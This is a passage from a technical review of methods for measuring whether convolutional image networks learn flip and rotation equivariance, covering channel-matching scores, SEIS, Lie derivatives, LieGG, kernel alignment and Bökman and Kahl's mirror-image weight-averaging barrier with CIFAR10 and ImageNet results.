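That column also shows a limit of the task-based test. Flipping the image left to right barely harms AlexNet's performance even without a correction, so a map has nothing to repair. A network would give this result if its left-facing and right-facing channels were perfectly paired, or if every channel were symmetric. The test is informative about upside-down flips and quarter turns, which AlexNet did not learn to ignore, but provides little information about the hidden map for left-right flips.

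From the third layer on, the map trained on the task gave a much lower classification error, while the sparse map predicted the features much better. Later work on model stitching, which uses a fitted layer to join parts of two different networks, found the same discrepancy. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that maps trained on a task produce features far outside the range that the receiving layers normally get. By this measure, a layer could appear more similar to other layers than to itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching features directly has the opposite problem, because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. So an error of 0.44 after correction shows that the later layers can use the corrected features, but these may differ from the features of an upright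 image.

*How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026), which studies linear maps for image editing, considers the effect on an image the most reliable way to judge a change to the features. Lenc and Vedaldi similarly reconstructed images from mapped HOG features, and these looked nearly identical to images reconstructed from the real features.

Another check is to fit a map for a transformation that the network had no reason to learn. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) does this for small networks without convolutions, trained on CIFAR10 to be equivariant to left-right mirroring. The fit was better for left-right mirroring than for up-down mirroring in every case. But some of the networks, which were trained to reconstruct their input, were also partly equivariant to up-down mirroring. So a good fit alone doesn't show that the network learned the symmetry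 from training.

### Matching channels one at a time

A fitted map may mix any number of channels. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, look instead for single channels that correspond to each other. Their score for channel $c$ under a transformation $g$ is

$$\max_{c'}\; S\Big([f(gx)]_c,\; g\,[f(x)]_{c'}\Big),$$

where $S$ measures how similar two channels are. In words, take channel $c$ for the transformed image, compare it with every transformed channel of the original image, and keep the best match. A layer's score is the average over its channels. If $c'$ must equal $c$, the same formula measures the invariance of a single channel. (This usage is slightly looser than the definition of invariance given earlier, since the response may still move with the image.)

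Earlier studies often used cosine similarity for $S$, which multiplies two channels position by position, sums the results, and divides by the product of the channels' norms. Cosine similarity depends on the average activation. For example, the channels (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding 2 to every value gives (3, 2, 3, 2) and (3, 3, 2, 2), which raises the similarity to 0.96, although the patterns differ as much as before. After ReLU no value is negative, and average activations vary from layer to layer, so a layer can score higher just because its channels are more active.

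Pearson correlation subtracts each channel's average first. It is 0 in both cases for the two channels above. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, Bruintjes and colleagues found that scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with activation size, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation.

They also tested the score on two small networks with hand-made filters. In the first, each filter was symmetric under rotation, and in the second, the filters were rotated copies of each other. The score correctly showed perfect invariance for the first network and perfect equivariance for the second. This confirms that the score is high when the structure is present, but the test did not measure how often it is also high without that structure.

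The main gap is that each channel chooses its best match independently. Suppose a layer has two left-facing dog detectors, $A$ and $C$, but only one right-facing detector, $B$. The correlations under a flip might be:

| | Flipped $A$ | Flipped $B$ | Flipped $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ on the mirrored image | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $B$ on the mirrored image | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $C$ on the mirrored image | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

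$B$ is the best match for both $A$ and $C$, and $A$ is the best match for $B$. The average best match is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.87. A permutation can use $B$ only once, so the best one swaps $A$ with $B$ and leaves $C$ in place, for an average of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.70. The score from independent matches is therefore never lower than the score of the best permutation, and it can be much higher.

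For quarter turns, the channel matches for different rotations must also be consistent. If a quarter turn takes channel 1 to channel 2 and channel 2 to channel 3, a half turn must take channel 1 to channel 3. Bruintjes and colleagues score each rotation separately and average the results, so their method does not ensure this.

Taking a maximum also favours layers with many channels and few positions. On a 2×2 grid, the correlation between two channels of independent, normally distributed noise is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so the highest of 512 such correlations would average 0.996. On a 32×32 grid, the highest of 64 would stay below about 0.1. Real channels are not noise. Averaging over images before taking the maximum would also reduce the problem, but the formula as written takes the maximum for each image. Repeating the comparison with mismatched images would measure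 the chance level.

The method also requires transformations that map the grid onto itself, so rotations must be multiples of 90 degrees. For these transformations, it is the most direct way to automate what Olah and colleagues did by eye.

### Assuming that channels stay in place

Many measures avoid the search by comparing each channel only with itself. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, average the cosine similarity between $[f(gx)]_c$ and $g[f(x)]_c$. They state that this does not allow for permuted or mixed channels, except in GCNNs, where they know the permutation and correct for it. When they trained ordinary networks on randomly rotated digits, the final outputs became more invariant, but the channel-by-channel measure hardly improved in any layer. They conclude that these networks do not learn equivariant layers "at least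 with respect to the naive" hidden map, in which each channel only rotates. Rotated copies could still exist, since the measure would also give a poor score to a layer with perfect copies in separate channels.

In an appendix, Kvinge and colleagues looked for such copies directly in the weights. They picked random filters from AlexNets trained on digits and searched the same layer for the filter closest to each one after some number of quarter turns. In an equivariant AlexNet, the distance was zero, as the design guarantees. In two ordinary AlexNets trained from scratch, one on rotated digits, the distance hardly changed during training, and in a pretrained one it rose slightly.

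Kvinge and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary networks are unlikely to learn rotated sets of filters, but they call the test preliminary and ask for more study. Their caution is justified, since the search includes a turn of zero degrees and therefore counts unrotated duplicates as matches. The distance also grows with the size of the weights, even if the shapes match equally well.

The *SEIS* measure (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) makes the same assumption less visibly. It arranges a layer's activations in a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each combination of an image and a channel, and builds a second matrix from the transformed images. It then removes minor variation from both and finds weighted sums of the rows in one matrix that correlate with weighted sums of the rows in the other. The average of these correlations is the equivariance score. An invariance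 score also checks whether the matching sums use the same positions.

SEIS needs no formula for how positions move, but it always compares matching columns of the two matrices, so channel 3 of an image is compared with channel 3 of its transformed version. In the five-pixel example, reversing the row swaps channels $a$ and $b$. The rule "reverse the positions" therefore turns the old $a$ into the new $b$, but SEIS searches for a single rule that turns the old $a$ into the new $a$ and does the same for every other channel, across all images.

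Lin and colleagues tested the method by rotating, shifting and rescaling the activations of one layer directly. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85, while unrelated activations scored near zero. Because every channel kept its place, the test could not reveal the problem with exchanged channels.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, October 2026) applies SEIS to a steerable network, which is exactly equivariant by design. Rotating the input to this network mixes its channels as well as moving positions. SEIS detected the equivariance when only the positions changed, but when the channels changed too, its score wrongly suggested that the information had been destroyed. The problem should be smaller for the gentle transformations in Lin and colleagues' own experiments, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees, because a channel still responds to much the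 same features after a slight turn.

### Measuring the response to a very small transformation

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, consider how the output begins to change when a transformation begins. Write $R_t$ for a rotation by a small angle $t$. The Lie derivative rotates the image by $t$, runs the network, rotates the output back, and measures the rate of change at $t=0$:

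$$\mathcal L f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} R_{-t}\,f(R_t x).$$

The Lie derivative $\mathcal L f(x)$ is zero if the output transforms in exactly the same way as the image. The local equivariance error is the average squared size of $\mathcal L f(x)$, divided by the number of outputs. It detects errors from shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which tests with whole-pixel shifts miss. The Lie derivative of a network also splits into one contribution per layer, and Gruver and colleagues used this to trace much of the error in convolutional networks to downsampling and activation functions.

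The user must choose how the output should rotate back. Any choice is mathematically allowed, and it can differ between layers. The published code rotates each channel back separately, like an image, if the output has a spatial grid, and leaves other outputs unchanged. These choices are right for class scores, which should not change, and for shifts, which do not exchange channels.

This measure gives the wrong answer for rotated copies. For example, the four edge channels spaced 45 degrees apart each have the response $\cos^2(\varphi-\theta)$ to an edge at angle $\varphi$ through the centre of the image, where $\theta$ is the channel's preferred angle. As the edge turns, each response changes at a rate of $-\sin 2(\varphi-\theta)$ per radian. The squares of the four rates add up to 2 for every edge, so the error is never zero. But the family is equivariant, because a turn of 45 degrees passes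 each response to the next channel, and for any smaller turn a linear map takes the old responses to the new ones.

Schlesinger and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They compared four networks that process sets of points in the plane and measured the error relative to the size of the features:

| Network | Lie derivative error | One minus kernel alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.000000 |
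| Trained on rotated examples | 0.3702 | 0.008651 |
| Trained without rotated examples | 0.6413 | 0.042468 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.460116 |

In both columns a lower number should mean a more equivariant network. However, the exactly equivariant network had the highest Lie derivative error and the untrained one had the lowest. The equivariant network's error was high because its features change under rotation, as they should. The untrained network's features were almost constant, so they hardly responded to any change in the input. Kernel alignment, described below, gave the correct order. This comparison is a serious objection to using the Lie derivative on hidden layers with an assumed map, but it does not affect Gruver and colleagues' comparisons of final class scores.

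This method does not work for flips. A 90-degree rotation can be made from many small rotations, but no series of small rotations or shifts turns a picture of a left-facing dog into its mirror image.

### Recovering the transformation from the network

With the methods so far, the researcher chooses a transformation and tests the network on it. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, reverse the question and ask which transformations leave a network's output unchanged. A matrix $\mathfrak h$, called a generator, describes the start of a continuous transformation by giving the direction in which each point begins to move. If a small step in that direction does not change the output $F$, then

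$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\mathfrak h_{ij}\,x_j=0$$

for every example $x$. Each example thus gives one linear equation for the entries of $\mathfrak h$, and the common solutions are the generators.

Take a function of two numbers, $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2$. Its derivatives are $2x_1$ and $2x_2$. The example (1, 0) gives $2\mathfrak h_{11}=0$, and (0, 1) gives $2\mathfrak h_{22}=0$. The example (1, 1) then gives $\mathfrak h_{12}+\mathfrak h_{21}=0$. Up to its scale, the only solution is

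$$\mathfrak h=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which generates rotations. The method has discovered that $F$ depends only on the distance from the origin.

For images, $\mathfrak h$ acts on pixel coordinates, so it has only four entries. With real data the equations never hold exactly, so LieGG finds the $\mathfrak h$ that comes closest to satisfying them. The symmetry variance measures how much the output still changes under the transformation found, and the symmetry bias measures how far that transformation is from a true rotation. On rotated digits, a six-layer network learned a fairly clean rotation, while a smaller two-layer network learned a rotation mixed with some stretching and shear.

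Moskalev and colleagues worked with fully connected networks, which have no channels in the sense used here. LieGG would also apply to a convolutional network, but it would show only that the output is invariant, not whether the network pools over rotated copies. Schlesinger and colleagues applied LieGG to an exactly equivariant network with vector outputs and found no symmetry, because the outputs rotated instead of staying the same. Like the Lie derivative, LieGG covers only transformations that can be built up from small steps, so it cannot detect symmetry under a flip.

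### Comparing relations between images

Schlesinger and colleagues looked for a test that needs no hidden map. If a layer is equivariant, its output for an image determines its output for the rotated image, and vice versa, so the two outputs share all their information. They checked this on all 65,536 possible 4×4 images of black or white pixels. For a filter that measures the change in brightness from left to right, the shared fraction was 0.195 after a quarter turn but 1 after a half turn. The half turn only reverses the sign of the output, and the test detected this relationship without requiring them to specify the sign change in advance.

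The test stops working when the outputs are so detailed that every image gives a different one. Each output then identifies its image, so even randomly paired outputs share all their information. With the raw 4×4 images as outputs, the random pairs scored exactly as high as the true ones. Lenc and Vedaldi warned about this trivial equivariance, in which a representation counts as equivariant only because it keeps all the information in the image.

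For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similar two sets of features are:

1. Run $n$ images through the network and subtract the average from each feature.
2. For each pair of images $i$ and $j$, multiply their features together and add up the products. Call the result $K_{ij}$.
3. Repeat this with the transformed images to get $K'_{ij}$.
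4. Compare the two tables of numbers:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K'^{\,2}_{ij}}}.$$

Swapping two channels doesn't change the table. For example, if we leave out the averages and two images give channel totals of (5, 1) and (4, 3), the products add up to $5\cdot4+1\cdot3=23$. After a flip that swaps the channels, the totals are (1, 5) and (3, 4), and the products still add up to 23. The same holds for any orthogonal map, which is a rotation or reflection of the feature space and preserves all lengths and angles. Moving positions around, as $\tau$ does, is also orthogonal. If the alignment is below 1, no orthogonal hidden map fits, and in particular no permutation does.

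A perfect alignment shows only that some orthogonal map fits the tested images, possibly with an offset and a change of overall scale. The map may not fit other images, so Schlesinger and colleagues call the condition necessary but not sufficient. Perfect alignment also doesn't identify the map. If a transformation replaced the channels $p$ and $q$ with $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$, the alignment would be 1, even though each new channel mixes both old ones.

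The restriction to orthogonal maps can also hide real copies. A network may learn the second member of a pair at double strength and compensate by halving the next layer's weights for it. In the example, the channel totals become (5, 2) and (4, 6), whose products add up to 32. After the flip they are (1, 10) and (3, 8), whose products add up to 83. The pair is as useful as before, but the relations between images have changed, so the alignment will generally fall below 1. Pearson correlation ignores such differences in strength, so the matching score of Bruintjes and colleagues would not change.

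Schlesinger and colleagues argue that one can always choose coordinates in which the rotations of an equivariant network act orthogonally. A trained network already has its own coordinates, however, so orthogonality is an assumption there. One can check this assumption by fitting a general linear map and an orthogonal map to the same features, as *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) does for DINOv2, a vision transformer. A negative score for the orthogonal map means that it predicts the features worse than their average would.

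Kernel alignment also responds weakly to small errors. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated the input to a steerable network by about 115 degrees, then dropped some positions from the output without blurring it first. The true equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, while the alignment went from 0.9994 to 0.9995, so an alignment of 0.999 does not mean an error of a tenth of a percent. The measure does separate structure from chance, since random pairings of the images scored only about 0.07.

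### What each method can establish

None of these methods searches for the best one-to-one matching of channels across a whole network. Aligning a network with its mirrored copy does search for that matching (see "How close is a trained network to its own mirror image?"). Channel shuffling, described earlier, shows only that the connections between channels matter.

| Method | Assumption about the hidden map | What a good score establishes | What remains open |
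|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear fit | Linear, with few entries per row | One map predicts the features of transformed images | Whether the map is a permutation |
| Linear fit with a task-based loss | Linear | Later layers can use the corrected features | Whether those features are realistic, and how channels behave under transformations the network already ignores |
| Best channel match | Each channel has a single counterpart | Most channels resemble some transformed channel | Whether the matches are one-to-one and consistent across rotations |
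| Each channel against itself | Channels stay in place | Single channels follow the transformation | Whether copies exist in other channels |
| SEIS | Linear in the positions, with channels in place | Spatial information survives within channels | Whether channels exchange or mix |
| Lie derivative | Chosen in advance, usually with channels in place | The output follows small transformations as assumed | Flips, and any hidden map other than the chosen one |
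| LieGG | None, but the output must be invariant | Which continuous transformations leave the output unchanged | Flips, and how the network achieves the invariance |
| Kernel alignment | Orthogonal | Some orthogonal map fits the tested images | Which map it is, and whether it permutes channels |

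## How close is a trained network to its own mirror image?

In 2023 Bökman and Kahl proposed a test that covers all the layers of a network together and uses each channel only once. They flip every filter of a trained network, line up the flipped network's channels with the original's, and average the two sets of weights. If every channel has an exact mirrored partner or is its own mirror image, the two networks are identical except for the order of their channels, and averaging changes nothing. If partners are missing or don't match exactly, the averaged network makes more mistakes.

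### The test step by step

1. Flip every filter from left to right. Call the original network $f$ and the flipped one $\hat f$. Mirrored filters applied to a mirrored image give the mirrored output, so $\hat f_k(x)=\tau f_k(\tau x)$ at every layer $k$.
2. Run both networks on the same training images and compute the correlation between each channel of $f_k$ and each channel of $\hat f_k$.
3. Find the permutation $P$ that maximises the total correlation between paired channels, $\sum_c \mathrm{corr}\big([f_k]_c,\,[\hat f_k]_{P(c)}\big)$. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, solves this exactly for each layer.
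4. Relabel $\hat f$ with these permutations, which leaves its function unchanged.
5. Average the weights of the two networks.
6. Rescale the channels of the averaged network, using a correction called REPAIR.
7. Measure the accuracy of the result on test images.

Steps 2 and 3 are known as activation matching, which *Convergent Learning* (2015) introduced to compare separately trained networks. Here, it compares each channel's response to an image with the mirrored responses of all channels to the mirror image. This is much like the score of Bruintjes and colleagues, except that two left-facing dog detectors can't both be matched to the same right-facing one.

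Write $A$ for test accuracy and $\bar f$ for the averaged network. The GCNN barrier is the accuracy lost, as a fraction of the average accuracy of the two networks that went in:

$$\text{GCNN barrier}=\frac{\tfrac12\big(A(f)+A(\hat f)\big)-A(\bar f)}{\tfrac12\big(A(f)+A(\hat f)\big)}.$$

If both networks classify 90 percent of images correctly and the average of the two classifies 85.5 percent, the barrier is 0.05. Leaving out the denominator gives the absolute barrier, here 4.5 percentage points.

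In the five-pixel example, the filters were $a=(1,2,0)$ and $b=(0,2,1)$. Flipping turns each into the other, matching swaps them back, and averaging the result with the original filters leaves them unchanged. If $b$ is slightly off, at $(0,2,0.8)$, the averages are $(0.9,2,0)$ and $(0,2,0.9)$, which again form an exact mirrored pair.

In general, the averaged kernel is $\bar\psi=\tfrac12\big(\psi+P_1\,\tau(\psi)\,P_0\big)$. If both permutations are their own inverses, mirroring all the filters in $\bar\psi$ has the same effect as permuting its channels, so $\bar\psi$ satisfies the kernel constraint exactly. The GCNN barrier therefore measures how much accuracy a network loses when we replace it with a nearby GCNN. A lopsided channel without a partner loses the most. For example, if $a$ is paired with itself, the average is (0.5, 2, 0.5), which no longer distinguishes left from right.

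### Correcting the averaged network

Averaging two channels that agree only partly makes the result vary less from image to image. If the channels have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that matched channels of separately trained networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them leaves about 70 percent of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance seems to build up with depth. In the last layers of an averaged network with 35 fully connected layers, the activations were nearly the same for every image.

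REPAIR rescales and shifts each channel so that its mean and standard deviation over the training images equal the averages for the two original networks. With a correlation of 0.4, the rescaling multiplies the first layer's activations by $1/\sqrt{0.7}\approx1.2$. For two ResNet50s trained separately on ImageNet, the correction reduced the absolute barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points.

REPAIR can also make poorly matched networks look well matched. In *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), averaging unaligned networks of eight times the usual width gave accuracy no better than chance, but adding REPAIR raised it above 70 percent. A low barrier is therefore weaker evidence that channels match if it appears only after REPAIR.

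### Why a network might resemble its mirror image

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights a little after each small batch of examples. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, two runs end with very different weights. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most of this difference comes from how the units are labelled. They proposed that, for wide enough networks, most results of SGD belong to a set in which any two networks can be relabelled so that averaging their weights barely reduces accuracy.

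Bökman and Kahl apply this to a network and its mirror image:

1. Start with random weights and make a second network by flipping all the filters. The flipped weights are as likely a random start as the original ones.
2. Train the first network on a series of images and the second on their mirror images, in the same order. At each step, the two networks produce the same outputs and make the same errors, so their weight updates are mirror images too.
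3. The second network therefore ends as the flipped copy of the first. If the training data contain every image and its mirror image equally often, this second run was exactly as likely as the first.
4. By the conjecture, relabelling should bring the two trained networks together, so there should be permutations with $\tau(\psi)\approx P_1\,\psi\,P_0^{\top}$ in every layer.

If each permutation is its own inverse, $P_0^{\top}$ equals $P_0$, and the last formula is the kernel constraint for flips. Bökman and Kahl therefore conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on flip-symmetric images are close to GCNNs. They call this a weaker version of the original conjecture because it concerns only a network and its own mirror image.

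They assume that the permutations undo themselves because it "seems intuitive". Roughly, this should hold when all the channels are clearly different. Flipping the filters twice restores them, so applying the approximate formula twice gives $\psi\approx P_1^2\,\psi\,(P_0^{\top})^2$. Relabelling the network by the squared permutations therefore leaves its weights almost unchanged, and with clearly different channels only the identity does that. But suppose a layer has two nearly identical left-facing detectors, $L_1$ and $L_2$, and two nearly identical right-facing ones, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The cycle $L_1\to R_1\to L_2\to R_2\to L_1$ fits about as well as two swaps, but takes four steps to return to the start. This does little harm to the averaged network, because the channels that the cycle mixes up are nearly the same.

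Step 4 contains a larger gap. The conjecture is that averaging lowers accuracy only slightly, which does not mean that the weights nearly coincide.

### What has happened to the conjecture

Entezari and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks without finding a clear counterexample, but they proved the conjecture only for wide networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. In 2022 Ainsworth and colleagues averaged pairs of ResNets trained on CIFAR10 with no barrier, but these networks were much wider than usual, and thin ones still had a barrier. Networks of ordinary width trained on ImageNet were also far from barrier-free, since the barrier between two ResNet50s was still 20 points after REPAIR.

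Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish a weak form of the claim, in which each pair of networks may need its own permutation, from a strong form, in which one permutation per network works for all pairs at once. They judge that earlier experiments support only the weak form, and only for sufficiently wide networks. The argument about mirror images needs only the weak form, because it concerns one pair at a time.

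Theoretical results are mixed. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study how the barrier between relabelled two-layer networks changes with width. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a barrier can remain even with permutations. The proof multiplies one layer's weights by a constant and divides the next layer's by the same constant, which moves the weights far away without changing the function. SGD may rarely reach such solutions, so the proof does not contradict the experiments.

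The more serious findings for the mirror test suggest that a low barrier is possible even when the weights differ considerably. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) examined permutations chosen to bring the weights of two networks as close together as possible. These permutations aligned only the strongest directions in each layer's weights and left the weights a considerable distance apart. Two networks can thus average well when they agree on those directions. By the same reasoning, a low GCNN barrier could occur despite many small violations of the kernel constraint.

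Averaging can succeed even without any agreement between channels. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged two VGG11s of 16 times the usual width without aligning them, and accuracy on CIFAR10 dropped by only 1.3 percentage points. Aligning the weights first increased the drop to 7.0 points. They explain that in very wide networks, each network's weights barely respond to the other network's features, so the averaged network runs both computations side by side and adds their results.

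A year later, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, achieved the same at normal width by searching for permutations that keep the two networks' features apart. The original VGG11s classified 86.7 percent of CIFAR10 images correctly. Averaging them gave 60.9 percent without a permutation, 80.4 percent with one that matched the weights, and 87.1 percent with one that separated the features.

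So a low barrier alone does not prove that channels match. This objection is weaker against the mirror test, because activation matching looks for agreement between channels, which is the opposite of separation. The 60.9 percent figure also suggests that networks of normal width do not separate by accident. Bökman and Kahl also show the matched filters of the first two layers, where the mirrored pairs are visible.

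### VGG11 on CIFAR10

Bökman and Kahl trained 24 networks of each kind and kept those that trained properly, which left 18 to 24 per kind. The last column gives the barrier for two separately trained networks of the same kind, which they merged with the same procedure.

| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier | Barrier between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 0.879 | 0.410 | 0.050 | not reported |
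| With flipped images | 0.901 | 0.282 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| With flipped images, plus an invariance loss after a fifth of training | 0.902 | 0.126 | 0.013 | not reported |
| With flipped images, plus an invariance loss throughout | 0.892 | 0.063 | 0.0019 | 0.037 |
| GCNN, with flipped images | 0.899 | 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 0.066 |

The invariance loss had by far the largest effect. It reduced the barrier from 0.040 to 0.0019, which is close to the value for a GCNN. This is striking because the loss compares only the network's final outputs for an image and its mirror image. It puts no direct pressure on the hidden layers, yet they came to satisfy the kernel constraint almost exactly. In the first layer of one such network, every filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. (Whether invariance forces the hidden layers into this form is the subject of "Must an invariant network permute its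 channels?")

Training on flipped images made much less difference, lowering the barrier only from 0.050 to 0.040. With about twenty networks of each kind, this difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, about twice the typical variation between networks. CIFAR10 probably already shows cars and horses facing both ways often enough for a network to learn both versions. Barrier measurements can't confirm this explanation. The section "What in training produces the structure?" discusses augmentation further.

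A barrier of 0.040 corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 90.1 to about 86.5 percent, so the averaged network makes over a third more errors than the original. The barrier between two separate networks was 0.051. So with ordinary training on CIFAR10, a network resembles its mirror image only slightly more than it resembles another network trained the same way. With the invariance loss, the barrier was 0.0019 for the mirror image and 0.037 for a separate network, a roughly twentyfold difference that general similarity between trained networks can't explain.

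The GCNNs show how much error the procedure itself introduces. A GCNN is identical to its mirror image up to relabelling, so its barrier should be zero. The remaining 0.0009 comes from faulty matching, mainly because layers contain many filters whose weights are all close to zero. Channels built from these filters carry almost no signal, so their correlations don't show which channels match.

The GCNN nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy with half as many weights, which fits the idea that much of an ordinary network is duplicated in mirrored form. But Bökman and Kahl got the highest accuracy, 0.915, with networks that had tied weights in only the first two convolutional layers, rather than exact symmetry in every layer. These networks were trained with the delayed invariance loss and had almost as many weights as an ordinary network. Their barrier was 0.0076.

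Untied networks seem to learn a mixture of symmetric channels and mirrored pairs. Bökman and Kahl tried to copy this by building GCNNs with a similar mixture, but their first attempts did no better than GCNNs made entirely of pairs.

### ResNet50 on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Bökman and Kahl mostly used trained networks that others had published. Two come from Torchvision, a public software library, and were trained on labelled images using its older and newer recipes. Four others are self-supervised, meaning they were trained without labels to produce similar outputs for differently cropped, recoloured and flipped versions of the same photograph. Each row of the table covers one network.

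| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier without REPAIR | Barrier with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchvision, newer recipe | 0.803 | 0.284 | 0.089 | 0.055 |
| Torchvision, older recipe | 0.761 | 0.228 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| Older recipe plus invariance loss | 0.754 | 0.070 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 0.746 | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | 0.704 | 0.292 | 0.190 | 0.118 |
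| SimSiam (self-supervised) | 0.683 | 0.174 | 0.252 | 0.121 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 0.753 | 0.169 | 0.184 | 0.166 |

The two ordinary supervised networks lost 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points when merged with their mirror images. Two separate ResNet50s lost 20 points when Jordan and colleagues merged them. The comparison is rough because the networks came from different sources, but the gap between the two kinds of merge is much wider than on CIFAR10. This suggests that each ResNet50 holds mirrored versions of its own features even where another ResNet50 has learned different ones.

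Bökman and Kahl derived their conjecture from the claim that separate networks agree up to relabelling. On ImageNet at normal width, their conjecture fits the measurements better than that claim does, so the mirrored structure needs some support besides the argument about random starts.

#### The self-supervised exception

The self-supervised networks are an exception to the pattern so far, in which networks whose outputs change little under a flip have low barriers. MoCo v3, DINO and SimSiam had lower invariance errors than the ordinary supervised networks, but their barriers were between 0.081 and 0.166. In absolute terms, the four self-supervised networks lost about 6 to 12 points, still less than the 20 points for two separate networks.

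Bökman and Kahl call the result curious and do not explain it. These networks may achieve their invariance without clean mirrored pairs, or the merging procedure may work poorly on them. Without REPAIR, the barriers of MoCo v3, BYOL and SimSiam were far higher, so averaging disturbed their activations strongly, and REPAIR may have undone only part of the damage. This fits DINO less well, since REPAIR lowered its barrier only from 0.184 to 0.166. The way researchers measure accuracy could also matter. Self-supervised networks have no classes to predict, so researchers usually freeze them and train a simple classifier on their final features. This classifier may be sensitive to small changes in features that never had to separate the classes by themselves. The GCNN barrier doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A channel-by-channel comparison of the same networks would help, because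 it does not involve averaging any weights.

#### An extra column of pixels

The usual ImageNet width of 224 pixels affects the barrier as well as the invariance error. Because of the strides, flipping the filters at this width does not produce a true mirror image of the original network. With the older recipe, flipping all the filters reduced accuracy from 76.1 to 74.6 percent before any averaging.

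This problem disappears at a width of 225 pixels, where the barrier for the network with the invariance loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.00007. Almost all of the small barrier at 224 pixels was therefore an artefact of the image size, and the learned filters matched their mirror images nearly perfectly. For SimSiam, the barrier fell only from 0.121 to 0.103, so strides do not explain why the self-supervised network is an exception.

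Bökman and Kahl write that changing the image size from 224 to 225 pixels lowers the GCNN barrier, but in their own results for the older recipe without the invariance loss, the barrier rises from 0.038 to 0.056. Part of this rise comes from how the barrier is defined. It compares the merged network with the average of the original and the flipped one, so a less accurate flipped network makes the barrier smaller. Measured against the original network alone, the losses are 0.047 at 224 pixels and 0.055 at 225. The remaining difference may be variation between the two networks, since one came from the public library and Bökman and Kahl trained the other. The newer recipe, whose flipped network was as accurate as the original even at 224 pixels, also had a barrier of 0.055. That figure is probably a fairer estimate for ordinary supervised training than 0.038.

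### Matches the test can miss

The permutation with the highest correlations may not preserve the most accuracy. A better permutation could lower the barrier, so the measured barrier is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest GCNN. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about separate networks: failing to find a good permutation does not show that none exists.

The barrier would also rise if a channel and its mirrored copy differed in strength. Suppose the copy is twice as strong, and the next layer compensates by giving it half the weight. The network is still invariant, but averaging gives both channels a strength of 1.5 and a next-layer weight of 0.75, so each contributes 1.125 instead of 1. Bökman and Kahl search only for permutations without such rescaling, although ReLU would allow it. The effect is probably small in practice because, as Entezari and colleagues note, training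 tends to balance the weights on either side of a channel.

Other activation functions allow copies that activation matching would miss. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* shows the first-layer filters of small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10 with a penalty for changing their output when the image is flipped. With tanh, for which negating the input negates the output, some filters had a mirrored copy and others had a copy that was both mirrored and negated. A negated copy has a correlation of −1 with the channel it mirrors, so maximising the correlations would pair that channel with a different one.

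Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the inputs reaching a layer usually vary in far fewer ways than the number of channels would allow, so very different weights can compute nearly the same thing on real images. Two channels may therefore behave as mirrored copies on every photograph even though their filters are not mirror images. Activation matching would pair them correctly, but averaging their weights might still produce a channel that works less well than either original.

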